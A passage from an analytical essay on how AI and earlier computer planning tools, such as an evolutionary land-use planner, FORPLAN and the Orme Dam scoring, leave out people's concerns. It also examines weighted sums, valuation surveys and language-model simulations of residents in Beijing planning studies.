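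All three methods mainly recommend turning cropland into forest. The evolved policies convert more cropland than the rules do and leave rangeland almost untouched. They recommend the most change in places such as the US Midwest, the Gulf of Guinea, South and Southeast Asia, continental Europe and the Pampas of South America, and little change in dry regions.

Young and colleagues then compared the 19.7 per cent policy with the perfect rule on each of 24,204 test cells, where a test cell is one place in one year. The policy did better than the rule on both carbon and land change in only one cell. A two-cell example with invented numbers shows how the policy can still do better on average.

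| | Dry cell | Fertile cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: land changed | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Simple rule: carbon absorbed (tonnes per hectare) | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Evolved policy: land changed | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Evolved policy: carbon absorbed (tonnes per hectare) | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The evolved policy changes less land but absorbs less carbon in the dry cell, and it absorbs more carbon but changes more land in the fertile cell. On average, though, it absorbs two-thirds more carbon for the same amount of change. The real policy works this way too. The perfect rule could change at most 35 per cent of any cell, while the evolved policy had no such cap and made very large changes in the few places where they had the most effect.

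This is a useful discovery about carbon, but the average doesn't show who bears the change. An average change of 20 per cent could mean that every cell changes by a fifth, or that one cell in five changes completely and the rest stay as they are. The planner's twelve inputs don't include how many people live in a cell, what they earn or whether they own the land, so the search can't distinguish an empty fertile plain from a crowded one.

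Fairness doesn't require equal change everywhere. Concentrating change where it absorbs the most carbon means less disruption in total, and a government could compensate the farmers who lose their fields, though it would first have to find out who they are. But no authority governs all the cells in the average. A government on the Gulf of Guinea that followed the policy would probably have to change much more of its land than the 19.7 per cent average, while the saving that justifies the policy appears only in the global total.

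Averages can mislead in the same way within a single city. In one of the Alan Turing Institute's sample answers, the DemoLand chatbot cites a positive average change as evidence that access to jobs has improved in deprived areas. In another, it reports that access improved in about 15.4 per cent of those areas. Both answers could be true of the same plan if a few areas gained a great deal, but a councillor who saw only the average would probably think that most deprived areas had benefited.

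### Sparing crops by removing pasture

Converting so much cropland could cause food shortages. Young and colleagues therefore ran the search again with a third objective, to minimise the change in cropland, on the assumption that the world now grows enough food. Some of the new policies beat the perfect rule on all three outcomes. One that the team examined in detail removed slightly less cropland than the rule and made up for this by removing more pasture.

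In Cognizant's *Discovering smarter land-use strategies with AI* (2025), Young wrote that the system shifted land from "pasture and other less essential areas" rather than converting cropland. That overstates the result, because the highlighted policy converted only slightly less cropland than the rule did. The planner also has no measure of how essential pasture is. It spared crops because the team told it to, and the judgment that pasture matters less came from people.

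Young and colleagues didn't study how the policy would affect herders, and nobody has carried it out, so the effects can only be inferred. If a government did carry it out, people who keep animals on managed pasture would lose grazing land to forest. A company with several ranches might absorb the loss, but a family with one pasture might have to sell its herd, losing a relational value as well as an income. Herders on natural rangeland would probably lose less, because the policies in the first experiment hardly changed it.

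This resembles the theorem about omitted attributes, in which the system takes resources from whatever the objective leaves out. The effect is milder here because pasture has some protection. Converting it increases the share of land changed, which counts against a plan. A fourth objective for pasture would protect herders more, but the search would then shift toward converting some other kind of land to save carbon.

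UT Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*, a university news release, quotes Young saying that the planner shouldn't plant forest everywhere because that would destroy rare habitats, the food supply and cities. The planner's limit on primary vegetation preserves many habitats, its crop objective helps to preserve the food supply, and it can't change cities at all. The designers protected the concerns they thought of, which didn't include grazing.

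### Seven points where a concern can drop out

The table below shows what happens to one invented concern as it goes through the planner. A village near the equator grazes its cattle on a 5-square-kilometre common and wants to keep it.

| Point | Choice in the planner | What happens to the common |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How can land use reduce emissions at the least cost? | Nobody asks whether the village wants any change |
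| Size of the map cell | About 770 square kilometres | The common is 0.65% of the cell and has no location within it |
| Pooled categories | One category for all managed pasture, one for all crops | The common counts the same as part of a commercial ranch |
| Missing data | National statistics fill gaps in local records | The map may not record the common as pasture |
| Limits fixed by designers | No changes to cities or primary vegetation | All the change has to come from land such as the common |
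| Outcome measured | Carbon and the share of land changed | Losing the common costs the same as losing any other 500 hectares |
| Averaging | One mean over all cells | The village can lose the whole common while the average change stays small |

Young and colleagues note that storing carbon on land can offset emissions from sectors that are harder to clean up. A farmer could reasonably ask why fields should become forest so that a factory elsewhere can keep emitting. Even with better data, the planner couldn't weigh the farmer's fields against the factory's emissions, because it compares only uses of land.

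Pooling affects crops as well as pasture. The planner puts all crops in a single category, so it treats a hectare of rice that feeds a family the same as a hectare of cotton for export. A policy that kept the cotton and gave up the rice would satisfy even the third objective, which is meant to protect food.

The planner uses the share of land changed as a proxy for economic effects. The textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, which uses the planner as a case study, explains that the effects themselves are hard to predict. UT Austin's release left out this distinction and credited the system with "minimizing economic disruptions". The proxy probably underestimates the disruption that the evolved policies would cause, because they make their largest changes where crops grow well, and good farmland is usually worth more to the people who work it than poor farmland. Changing a fifth of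 the land in this way is therefore likely to do more economic damage than spreading the same amount of change evenly.

The limits can protect people as well as leave out their concerns. Many people who live in the untouched parts of the Amazon would welcome the ban on changing primary vegetation, which keeps every policy out of those areas. The ban on changing cities spares city dwellers but puts all of the change on rural people. It also rules out some mild options, such as planting trees on derelict city land.

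### Missing data in New Zealand and eThekwini

Where LUH2 lacks local information, it spreads national statistics evenly across the map. As a result, it classifies the Great Victoria Desert, northeastern Siberia and northern Africa almost entirely as primary vegetation, and the surrogate wrongly predicts that converting this land to crops would release a lot of carbon. If herders or hunters use some of it, the map records their land as untouched. This omission happens to protect them here, because the planner can't change primary vegetation, but under different limits it could make their land look available for conversion.

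Some data gaps exist because of what earlier authorities chose to measure. In The Conversation, researchers from Kuaha Matahiko, an open-access project that compiles land and water data, write that New Zealand's environmental databases largely reflect the priorities of state-led agricultural science and systematically neglect mātauranga Māori, or Māori knowledge. An AI model trained on those databases will learn most about the places and problems that interested agricultural scientists. Funding new monitoring would not recover the measurements that earlier scientists left out.

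The researchers found strong interest in AI among Māori tribal groups, whose overstretched environmental organisations hope to use it to combine scattered datasets and analyse them cheaply. The project has built a working model for this purpose. The researchers don't conclude that Māori should avoid AI, but they want designers to allow for past gaps and fill them where possible. They also support Indigenous peoples' right to own and govern data about their communities and lands.

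They also warn of a "precision trap", in which people mistake detailed figures for accurate ones. Users of the land planner's online demo could easily fall into it. For one cell in the United Kingdom, the planner recommends changing 28.96 per cent of the land to cut emissions by 26.02 tonnes of carbon per hectare. It gives both figures to two decimal places, but gives no margin of error for the carbon forecast.

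Collecting the missing data can raise new concerns. In eThekwini, the South African municipality that includes Durban, about 314,000 households live in 580 informal settlements, on land that nobody has surveyed or declared residential. Many of them face floods, and the city needs to know where they are so it can plan services. Officials used to mark the settlements by hand on aerial photographs. In 2021, the city asked for help from UNITAC, a UN technology centre, which developed BEAM, a program that finds the outlines of buildings in the photographs. Tonnarelli and Mora studied the project in *Responsible AI for Cities* while the city was still testing the program.

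BEAM was 94 per cent accurate on the photographs from 2019 but did worse on those from 2020, because the weather, the season and the time of the flight affect the images, so UNITAC had to retrain it. Responsibility then passed from the department for human settlements to the city's central mapping unit, which had more technical expertise and wanted a map of every building in the city. Nobody retrained BEAM for this wider task, so it did poorly on the larger buildings in formal neighbourhoods and industrial areas. The transfer also turned a project that began with the needs of informal settlements into a general map of the city, though nobody had decided that those needs mattered less.

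Tonnarelli and Mora interviewed thirteen managers and technical officers from the city and UNITAC. Most saw no need to involve residents, reasoning that BEAM would only do faster what officials already did by hand. That is a fair argument about drawing roof outlines, but it doesn't cover what the city might do with the map. UNITAC itself raised the concern that someone could use the map to find illegally occupied land and enforce evictions, although South African law already regulates evictions. The city could use the same map to protect a household from flooding or to evict it, and officials who never speak to residents can't know which of the two worries them more. The program wasn't fully in operation at the time of the study, so there is no evidence yet of either outcome.

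### What a proof of concept can leave out

Young and colleagues call their planner a proof of concept and list many of its gaps. It doesn't distinguish between types of crops, and its carbon values reflect the recent past, so they leave out the effects of fires, droughts and a warmer climate. It also assumes that converting land costs the same in every region, and each plan covers only one year. The researchers suggest adding objectives for water use, nitrate pollution and food production. They have a method for estimating the forecasts' uncertainty but haven't yet applied it to the planner.

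Simplicity is reasonable in a first version meant to test whether the method works. The crop experiment is good evidence that the team can add a concern once someone has named it and supplied data. The demo also gives users some control. If they think a plan removes too much pasture, they can move a slider to restore it and see the effect on emissions and the share of land changed.

The strength of this defence depends on who gets to name the concerns. *Building a Decision-Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues* (Miikkulainen, Banifatemi and colleagues, 2023) reports on a UN workshop about Project Resilience, where one speaker called carbon emissions deeply political. Participants listed the stakeholders in such a platform as sponsors, users, governments, volunteers, domain experts, AI specialists and data sources, but did not mention the people who live on the land. The platform's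 current site, Cognizant's *Project Resilience*, invites the general public to suggest policies and share feedback, but the comment section on the planner's page contains only the words "no discussion yet".

The risk to farmers and herders is hypothetical for now, because the team's published accounts don't name any government that has used the land planner. In August 2025, Cognizant described partnering with stakeholders as the next step. An earlier tool from the same group, which recommended restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic, did inform Iceland's decision on how to open its schools in autumn 2021. Members of Project Resilience have also applied the method to controlling chlorine in water, in *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems* (2025).

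The gaps matter beyond this planner because other researchers build on similar designs. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) divides its region into cells, describes each by its shares of different land uses, and trains a system to transfer land between uses. The paper takes this template from earlier work on carbon emissions in cities and replaces the carbon objective with the total value of the basin's ecosystem services, meaning the benefits people get from nature. This total can cover more of what people care about than carbon does, provided somebody can put a value on each benefit.

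## Can every concern be turned into a number?

Planners were trying to put a value on every benefit of land long before they had AI systems. Two American cases from around 1980 are unusually well documented. Planners for the national forests priced what they could and protected the rest with limits. In a dispute over a dam in Arizona, planners tried to score everything, including the removal of a Native American community from its land.

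### FORPLAN and the national forests

The Forest Service manages about 191 million acres, and since the 1970s Congress has required it to write a plan for each forest. In December 1979, the agency made a computer model called FORPLAN its main planning tool.

FORPLAN used linear programming, which finds the best mix of activities when each unit of an activity adds a fixed amount to the result and uses a fixed amount of a limited resource. Planners divided a forest into areas, listed the ways of managing each one, such as clear-cutting followed by natural regrowth, and entered the expected costs and yields for a hundred years or more. The program then picked the combination with the highest present net value, which is the value of what the forest yields minus the cost of producing it, with later sums counting for less. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, for example, timber that will sell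 for 100 dollars in fifty years counts as 14 dollars today.

*Forest Service Planning* (1992), written for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, is the fullest official account of FORPLAN's strengths and gaps. The model did not automatically favour logging. In one of the report's examples, a unit of recreation is worth $10, a unit of timber is worth $8, and each costs $6 to provide, so the model favours recreation as far as the constraints allow. But only timber had a true market price, so planners had to estimate what recreation and the other uses were worth.

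People also value things about a forest that they never use, such as the survival of an endangered species or the chance to leave the place intact for later generations. Economists call these nonuse values, and FORPLAN included them only as constraints. A plan had to meet each constraint but got no credit for exceeding it. Suppose a constraint requires 1,000 hectares of old forest for owls. A plan that keeps 3,000 hectares gets no credit for the other 2,000, so if their timber would sell for even a dollar more than it costs to fell, the model selects a plan that fells them.

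The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this structure treated healthy ecosystems as a restriction on production rather than a goal of forest management. Congress had already barred the Forest Service from managing the forests solely for the highest returns.

Constraints could also obscure the reasons for them. One of the strictest required that the timber harvest never decline from one period to the next. In many western forests with a lot of old trees, planners used this rule as a stand-in for social, political or environmental limits on logging. Someone who relaxed the rule to raise timber output could therefore remove an old forest's protection without knowing it.

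The US Forest Service's review of the process, *Searching for a Common Vision*, drew on workshops with forest users and officials. When users asked why the agency was considering some options and not others, officials often told them that FORPLAN had determined the list. But people had set many of the model's constraints beforehand, and these often shaped the results more than the optimisation did. Staff turnover made this worse, because many officials who finished the plans didn't know how tightly their predecessors had restricted the model. The reviewers didn't blame linear programming itself, but they wanted a team of specialists to draw up the options first and then use a simpler FORPLAN, in a "minor supporting role", to analyse the trade-offs.

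FORPLAN could compare hundreds of thousands of combinations, and it made foresters, biologists and archaeologists put their assumptions in a common form. Some observers hoped this would stop foresters from imposing their own aims. Yet its principal author, K. Norman Johnson, wrote that its complexity helped the national forests "insulate themselves from their critics". Forest managers also rarely chose the plan with the highest present net value, so they evidently considered things that this measure left out. The public could see that managers had passed over the highest-scoring plan, but not necessarily what they had gained by doing so.

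### The Orme Dam

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that builds dams in the western states, spent more than forty years promoting Orme Dam, at the meeting of the Salt and Verde rivers in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, where about 400 people lived, most of them Yavapai. Wendy Espeland, a sociologist who had worked on the bureau's study for a year as a social analyst, wrote about the dispute in *The Struggle for Water* (1998). The book follows the older engineers who wanted the dam, the younger officials who wanted a rational way to decide, and the Yavapai.

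For the first thirty years, the bureau's reports on the dam did not mention the Yavapai. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, Espeland (1994) credits the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 with changing this, because it required agencies to study a project's effects and compare the project with alternatives. In the bureau's first analysis of how the dam would affect the Yavapai, in 1976, its consultants reasoned that the community had survived earlier removals and would probably survive another.

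The Yavapai voted overwhelmingly against the dam that year, according to the Indigenous rights organisation Cultural Survival. The Carter administration dropped it from the federal budget in 1977, but Arizona's members of Congress pressed for a new study. The younger officials who ran that study hoped a scientific procedure would give the public a larger part in the decision and restore trust in the bureau.

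They expressed economic effects in dollars and public preferences as scores. For social effects, they created a Social Well-Being Account, which rated and weighted each effect of a plan and combined the results into one number. This account included the forced removal of the Yavapai alongside flood protection and the removal of a small number of other residents.

The Yavapai objected to weighing their land against other things at all, even though the analysts had given its significance a large weight and cited the community's history to justify it. One teenager said, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." Many Yavapai believed that they could be Yavapai only on the land where their ancestors had lived and were buried, so no money or other land could replace it.

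The scoring method also handled history poorly. In the winter of 1875, soldiers marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles from a reservation where the government had promised they could stay forever. Many died on the way. That history is the same whichever dam the government builds, so it could not affect a comparison of the dams' forecast effects. Espeland argues that leaving it out made moving the Yavapai look more like moving anyone else. Past policy also distorted the land's apparent worth. For nearly eighty years, the government had refused to let the Yavapai develop the reservation because it expected to move them, and supporters of the dam then argued that the community was wasting the land.

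When President Theodore Roosevelt created the reservation in 1903, he promised that nobody would force the Yavapai to move again. One man asked Espeland where the studies said "You shouldn't break a promise". An analyst could have added a column for broken promises, since building Orme Dam would have broken this one and some alternatives would not. But in a weighted total, enough flood protection would have outweighed the broken promise, and a promise that can be broken whenever the benefits are large enough is of little use to the people who rely on it.

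The government did offer compensation. Under federal law (43 USC 1522), the Secretary of the Interior would have had to add 2,500 acres to the reservation, on top of other payments. The sociologist Frank Dobbin points out in *The Struggle for Water* (1999), his review of Espeland's book, that when the Yavapai said the land was not for sale, the newer officials assumed they wanted more money. An official who assumes that everything has a price will interpret any refusal as a request for more money.

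In September 1981, nearly a hundred Yavapai walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol in Phoenix, recalling the march of 1875. Later that year, Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme Dam. The government chose instead to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere. Espeland criticizes the scoring, but she also writes that without the legal duty to prepare alternatives, nobody would have devised this compromise and the bureau would surely have built Orme.

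### How a weighted sum works

The Social Well-Being Account was a kind of weighted sum, and many optimisers that search through land-use plans also combine their criteria in this way. For three criteria, the formula is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

where each x is a plan's score on one criterion, each w is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an authority compares two invented sites for a dam on energy, cost and the condition of a sacred site. Scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is better, so a cheap dam scores high on cost. A score of 0 for the sacred site means that the dam destroys it.

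| | Energy | Cost | Sacred site | Total with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Site B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Site A wins even though building there would destroy the sacred site. With these weights, one point of energy makes up for two points of damage to the sacred site, and whoever sets the weights decides that trade-off. If energy and cost keep equal weights and the sacred site has a weight of w, site A scores 9 × (1 − w). Site B scores 6 whatever the weights are, so it wins when w is greater than one third.

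The same weight can mean different things on different scales. Analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst option on the list gets 0 and the best gets 10. Site A then scores (10, 10, 0) and site B scores (0, 0, 10), so B wins only if the sacred site's weight is above 0.5. A resident who gave the sacred site a weight of 0.4 would be choosing B on the original scale and A on the rescaled one, even though neither dam had changed. Analysts who ask people for weights therefore need to tell them what the two ends of each scale stand for.

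Giving the sacred site a larger weight does not firmly protect it either. With a weight of 0.35 for the sacred site and 0.325 for each of the others, site B beats site A by 6.0 to 5.85. If engineers then find a cheaper design for A, which raises its scores to (10, 10, 0), A wins again by 6.5 to 6.0. A very large weight causes a different problem. At 0.8 for the sacred site and 0.1 for each of the others, site B beats a plan with scores of (9, 9, 5) by 6.0 to 5.8. The authority would give up a great deal of energy and money to avoid slightly more damage.

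Suppose instead that a minimum standard requires the sacred site to score at least 5. Both versions of site A are then rejected, however much energy they produce. The (9, 9, 5) plan passes, and with the original weights it beats site B by 8.2 to 6.0. The standard separates whether a dam may destroy the site from how much minor damage is acceptable.

A minimum score of 5 rules out a plan that scores 4.9, even if that plan is excellent in every other way, and it may rule out every plan on the list. If the minimum is the sacred site's only protection, a plan that scores 10 also gets no credit over one that scores 5. Old forest had this problem under FORPLAN. An authority can avoid it by combining a minimum score, to prevent destruction, with a weight for scores above the minimum.

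Weighted sums can also rule out compromises. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on energy and protection of the sacred site. No plan beats the third on both criteria, so it is on the Pareto front. But it scores 4 with any weights that add up to 1, while one of the other two always scores at least 5. People who want some energy and some protection would never see the third plan win and might conclude that no compromise existed.

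The economist Herbert Simon proposed looking for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, and called this satisficing. *Urban decision-making is not so much a matter of intelligence* (Lami and Moroni, 2026) quotes his observation that satisficing, unlike optimising, does not require a common measure of all the options. An authority can check whether each plan meets separate standards for energy, cost and the sacred site without deciding how much energy the site is worth. If several plans pass, however, it still needs a way to choose among them.

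### Asking people to name a price

Economists have several ways of pricing things that nobody sells. They can estimate the value of recreation from what visitors spend on travel. They can also ask people how much they would pay, which is called contingent valuation. For example, they might ask households whether they would accept an extra 50 dollars a year on their electricity bills to keep a river undammed. They show different households different amounts and use the answers to estimate the average amount a household would pay. If that average is 30 dollars and the region has a million households, they value the free-flowing river at 30 million dollars a year.

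*Valuing the Environment for Decisionmaking*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that adding up the amounts people are willing to pay requires those amounts to relate to well-being in a comparable way for everyone. But a rich household may offer 500 dollars for a slightly better view, while a poor one can offer only 50 to keep its fishing ground. Analysts can give poor households' answers more weight, though someone has to choose the weights.

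The result also depends on how many people are on each side. If 400 residents would each pay 1,000 dollars a year to stay on their land, the survey records 400,000 dollars. If a million households in a nearby city would each pay 5 dollars for the dam, it records 5 million. The question itself is unfair to the residents, because it asks what they would pay for land that is already theirs. Asking how much money they would accept to leave respects their ownership, but some would say no amount is enough, and even one such answer makes it impossible to calculate an average.

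Other people answer "zero" because they reject the question. Economists call this a protest answer. Suppose that in a group of ten, six people would pay 50 dollars each, two would pay nothing because they don't care about the river, and two write zero because they think nobody should sell it. If the analyst counts the protests as zeros, the average is 30 dollars, and the people who object most strongly have lowered the river's value. If the analyst drops them, the average is 37.50 and their answers have no effect on it. An analyst who reports the number of protests and the reasons for them at least lets officials see that some people rejected the question.

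The answers also depend on which effects the survey describes. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *Valuation in the Anthropocene* (2017) describes a pilot study that asked Americans how much they would pay to change the operation of Glen Canyon Dam, also in Arizona. The researchers told some participants how a change might affect Native American tribes, and others how it might affect rural communities in the West. Some read about both, and others read that power companies might burn more fossil fuel and pollute the air. Each addition significantly reduced what people would pay for the change, and a significant share of participants would have paid to keep the dam running as it was. A survey that left these effects out would have produced a higher figure, and readers could not have known from the figure that anything was missing. The researchers still concluded that it is usually right to take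 more values into account.

An offer of money can change an answer even more. In *The Cost of Price Incentives*, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee (1997) describe a survey in central Switzerland, where the government was considering a site for nuclear waste. Of the 305 residents surveyed, 50.8 per cent said they would accept the site in their community. When they were asked again and told that parliament had decided to pay all residents compensation every year, acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. The amount offered varied between about 2,200 and 6,500 dollars per person. When the interviewers raised it, only one of the people who had refused the first offer changed their mind.

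If people only compared costs and benefits, the payment should have made the site more acceptable. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and that the payment displaced this motive. They also checked whether the offer of money had suggested to residents that the site was dangerous, and found little sign that it had. The result shows that a price can fail to measure an attitude because offering it changes the attitude. It doesn't show that these residents held a protected value against nuclear waste, since half of them had at first agreed to take it.

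People don't always stand by the protected values they state. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that some people who had called a value absolute became willing to trade it off after thinking about counterexamples, or when the harm to it was small and unlikely. Officials therefore have some reason to ask follow-up questions when a resident says "never". The Yavapai's refusal was much stronger evidence than a survey answer, because they had maintained it for years, voted on it and turned down real compensation.

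### Hard to measure, or impossible to compare?

Some concerns lack a number only because nobody has measured them well. The damage from a future flood is uncertain, but better maps and records will improve the estimate, and most people accept that money can make up for a ruined carpet. But if two values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can measure both, more data will not help.

The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for whether two options can be compared in value in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a fisher can't say whether life on the river is better or worse than a job in town that pays $40,000. If the two were equal in value, an extra $1,000 would make the job better. But the fisher may find the choice no easier at $41,000. Then neither life is better and they aren't equal either, so Raz concludes that they can't be compared in value.

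Ruth Chang draws a different conclusion from such cases in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). She argues that two things can be "on a par", meaning comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. In one of her examples, Mozart was plainly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so composers and sculptors can be compared in creativity. We can then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. It would be strange if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too, even though we have no unit of creativity for measuring which of them had more.

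A simpler explanation for the fisher's hesitation is that the fisher doesn't yet know what life in town is like. A visit might settle the matter. Hesitation alone therefore can't show that two values are incommensurable, and an authority that treats every hard choice as one between incommensurable values will stop gathering information too soon.

If Chang is right, officials can still give reasons for choosing between a dam and a sacred site, even without a common unit. On Raz's view, reasons may not settle the choice, which makes it more important who decides. In either case, an analyst cannot calculate the answer from a table of weights.

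Espeland explains that Raz also describes "constitutive incommensurables", cases where incommensurability is part of a relationship. Someone who would sell a friendship for the right price doesn't understand what it is to be a friend. Friends can still weigh other things against each other's company. A person can miss a friend's birthday to earn a day's wages, for example, without being willing to sell the friendship. Espeland applies the idea to the Yavapai, for whom refusing to put a price on the land was part of being Yavapai. Most relational values don't require refusing a price. A family may have a deep attachment to a river and still accept a good offer for its house.

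*Realms of Value* (2006) draws on a dispute over the Grand Staircase-Escalante national monument in southern Utah. It argues that people think the values in such a dispute can't be measured on a common scale because they belong to different realms, each with its own idea of what valuing something means and its own way of expressing it. A rancher's accounts and a prayer both express the worth of a place, but converting the prayer into dollars loses most of what it expressed.

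Greater computing power doesn't remove this difficulty. Lami and Moroni recount critics' argument that cost-benefit analysis exceeds the limits of human rationality, because nobody can gather and process everything a full comparison requires. They reason that if AI could overcome those limits, cost-benefit analysis might again become the most practical method. But better forecasts supply only missing facts, and calculation errors were not why the Yavapai rejected the bureau's comparison.

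### The case for using numbers anyway

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that an authority can't avoid trade-offs by refusing to write them down, because it gives something up whether or not it builds the dam. If it protects the sacred site at a cost of 30 million dollars a year, it has decided that the site is worth at least that much, and if it builds the dam, it has decided that the site is worth less than the gains.

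They also warn that a concern without a number often gets a weight of zero. The history of Orme Dam supports them. According to Espeland, the bureau had often excluded information that was hard to quantify, and the Yavapai were missing from thirty years of its reports. Even a badly wrong number can be closer to the truth than zero. In the earlier valley example with two omitted concerns, giving them even a tenth of the weight of the others led to a better result than leaving them out.

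The Forest Service had the same problem internally. Managers had targets for timber, which is easy to measure, but lacked yearly measures for most other benefits. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most employees thought the agency rewarded timber production above all other uses, although the employees themselves tended to value recreation most, followed by wildlife and water. One remedy the office put to Congress was more measurement, with targets for everything the public considered important, including nonuse values and the condition of ecosystems.

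Opponents of development can use numbers too. Environmental critics argued that many federal timber sales cost the government more than they earned and damaged other resources. They needed figures for costs and receipts to make that argument.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under President Obama, makes the general case for cost-benefit analysis in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018). He argues that people pay too much attention to vivid dangers and overlook the side effects of preventing them. Cost-benefit analysis makes officials look at all the effects, including those on people without a strong lobby. Suppose one safety rule costs 50 million dollars for each life it saves and another costs 1 million. Moving 100 million dollars from the first rule to the second would save 100 people instead of 2. If officials refused to calculate because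 life is priceless, they would let 98 more people die without having decided to.

An order that President Obama signed in 2011 allows agencies to consider equity, human dignity and fairness in words where they can't quantify them. When a value has no reliable price, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis, which means working out how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to justify the known cost. In the dam example, officials would have to decide only whether protecting the sacred site is worth giving up 30 million dollars a year, not whether the site is worth 40 million or 400 million.

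The same reasoning applies to constraints. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that analysts can calculate the value implied by a constraint in a linear program by finding how much the objective would improve if they relaxed it. Forest planners rarely did so because it took time and money. If they had done it more often, the public could have seen how much each limit on logging reduced the objective and argued about whether the limit was worth that loss.

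### Which concerns the reply answers

This reply is convincing for outcomes that people are willing to trade off against each other, such as flood damage, air pollution, travel time, most recreation and many harms to wildlife. People may dispute the estimates, but they generally accept that a large enough gain in one can make up for a small loss in another. An authority that leaves out such outcomes because they are hard to measure usually does more harm than one that includes a rough estimate and states how uncertain it is.

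The reply only partly works for distribution. An analyst can report gains and losses separately for the city and the reservation, or give more weight to losses among poor people. But a single total again hides how the gains and losses are divided. Defenders of the single total sometimes point out that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but this does little for the losers if no one pays them or if they don't want the money.

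Measurement does not answer concerns about consent, broken promises or the right to decide. Besides an unmeasured preference about the reservoir, the Yavapai had a claim to the land and a promise from a president. Even with a larger number in the Social Well-Being Account, sufficient benefits could still have outweighed both. Ascher and Steelman (2006) want to move the debate away from refining cost-benefit methods and towards democratic processes that represent the public's full range of values. This is the better direction for rights and promises, although a vote can also go against a small community.

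Rights sometimes have to give way, for example when a dam is the only way to prevent thousands of deaths, so a minimum standard may need an exception for emergencies. But deciding that an emergency is serious enough to override a promise is different from giving the promise a weight in advance and letting a search find where breaking it lowers the total score least.

An authority can calculate and publish what it would give up by keeping a promise. For Orme Dam, that was the difference in cost and flood protection between building it and changing the other dams. Phoenix taxpayers could have debated whether to accept that difference without anyone putting a price on the reservation.

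## Can a language model speak for the people a plan affects?

Public debates take months to organise, and the people with the most at stake may not be able to attend. To save time, authorities can use a language model to simulate residents by predicting their answers, but this can produce opinions that nobody holds. They can also use a model to summarise what real residents have written, though the summary can leave out some of their opinions. Some other tools go further, by mediating between residents or recommending that officials approve a plan.

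### A thousand simulated residents in Beijing

*Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (Zhou, Lin and Li, 2024), a study from Tsinghua University, simulated an entire public consultation to redesign two Beijing communities. Huilongguan is a commuter town of about 85,000 people, and Dahongmen is an older district of about 73,000. In each community, the system could assign each of 42 plots to one of eight uses: school, hospital, clinic, business, office, recreation, park or open space.

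The system creates 1,000 simulated residents for each community. It draws their age, gender, education and family size from population statistics, gives each one a home address, and adds residents from vulnerable groups, such as old people living alone and migrants who rent. The language model then plays each resident and lists the three to five land uses the resident needs most. For an old person living alone, the list may include a clinic.

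Next, the model takes the role of a chief planner and drafts a plan for all 42 plots. The system divides the community into four neighbourhoods, and simulated residents in each discuss the draft, raising objections and arguing with one another. The model revises the plan in response. Finally, a fixed check compares the new plan with minimum requirements, such as six schools, and sends any shortfall back to the chief planner to correct.

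*Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning* (Zhou and Jin, 2024) describes a second version in which fifty residents spoke in each of three rounds and the others received a summary. GPT-3.5 played the residents and GPT-4 played the planner. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

Zhou and colleagues scored the plans from 0 to 1 on four measures. Service is the average share of facility types within 500 metres of a resident's home. Ecology is the share of residents who live within 300 metres of a park or open space. Satisfaction resembles service, but counts only the land uses on each resident's own list. A resident who lists a clinic, a park, a school and an office, and has three of them within 500 metres, scores 0.75. Inclusion is the average satisfaction score among the vulnerable residents.

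The table gives the scores for Huilongguan first, then Dahongmen. The reinforcement learning system learned by trial and error to raise the service and ecology scores.

| Source of the plan | Service | Ecology | Satisfaction | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.491 / 0.690 | 0.505 / 0.664 | 0.708 / 0.691 | 0.698 / 0.701 |
| Professional planners | 0.713 / 0.633 | 0.586 / 0.723 | 0.692 / 0.750 | 0.714 / 0.755 |
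| Reinforcement learning | 0.773 / 0.671 | 0.747 / 0.880 | 0.708 / 0.576 | 0.716 / 0.597 |
| Language model, before discussion | 0.750 / 0.729 | 0.746 / 0.755 | 0.735 / 0.756 | 0.719 / 0.777 |
| Language model, after discussion | 0.756 / 0.760 | 0.714 / 0.739 | 0.784 / 0.784 | 0.764 / 0.794 |

After discussion, the language model's plans had the highest satisfaction and inclusion in both communities, but scored slightly lower on ecology. In Huilongguan, however, a random plan that met the minimum requirements scored 0.708 on satisfaction, while the team of eight professional planners scored 0.692. The professionals are unlikely to have served residents worse than chance, so the satisfaction score probably captures little of what makes a plan good.

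The measure is also circular, because the language model wrote the residents' wishes, spoke for the residents in the discussions and then revised the plan. The rise in satisfaction shows that the model can fit a plan to wishes it generated. Satisfaction and inclusion fell by 4.7 to 8.0 per cent when Zhou and Jin removed the residents' profiles from the discussions, so the profiles affect the plan. But neither experiment compared the simulated wishes with those of people who live in Huilongguan or Dahongmen.

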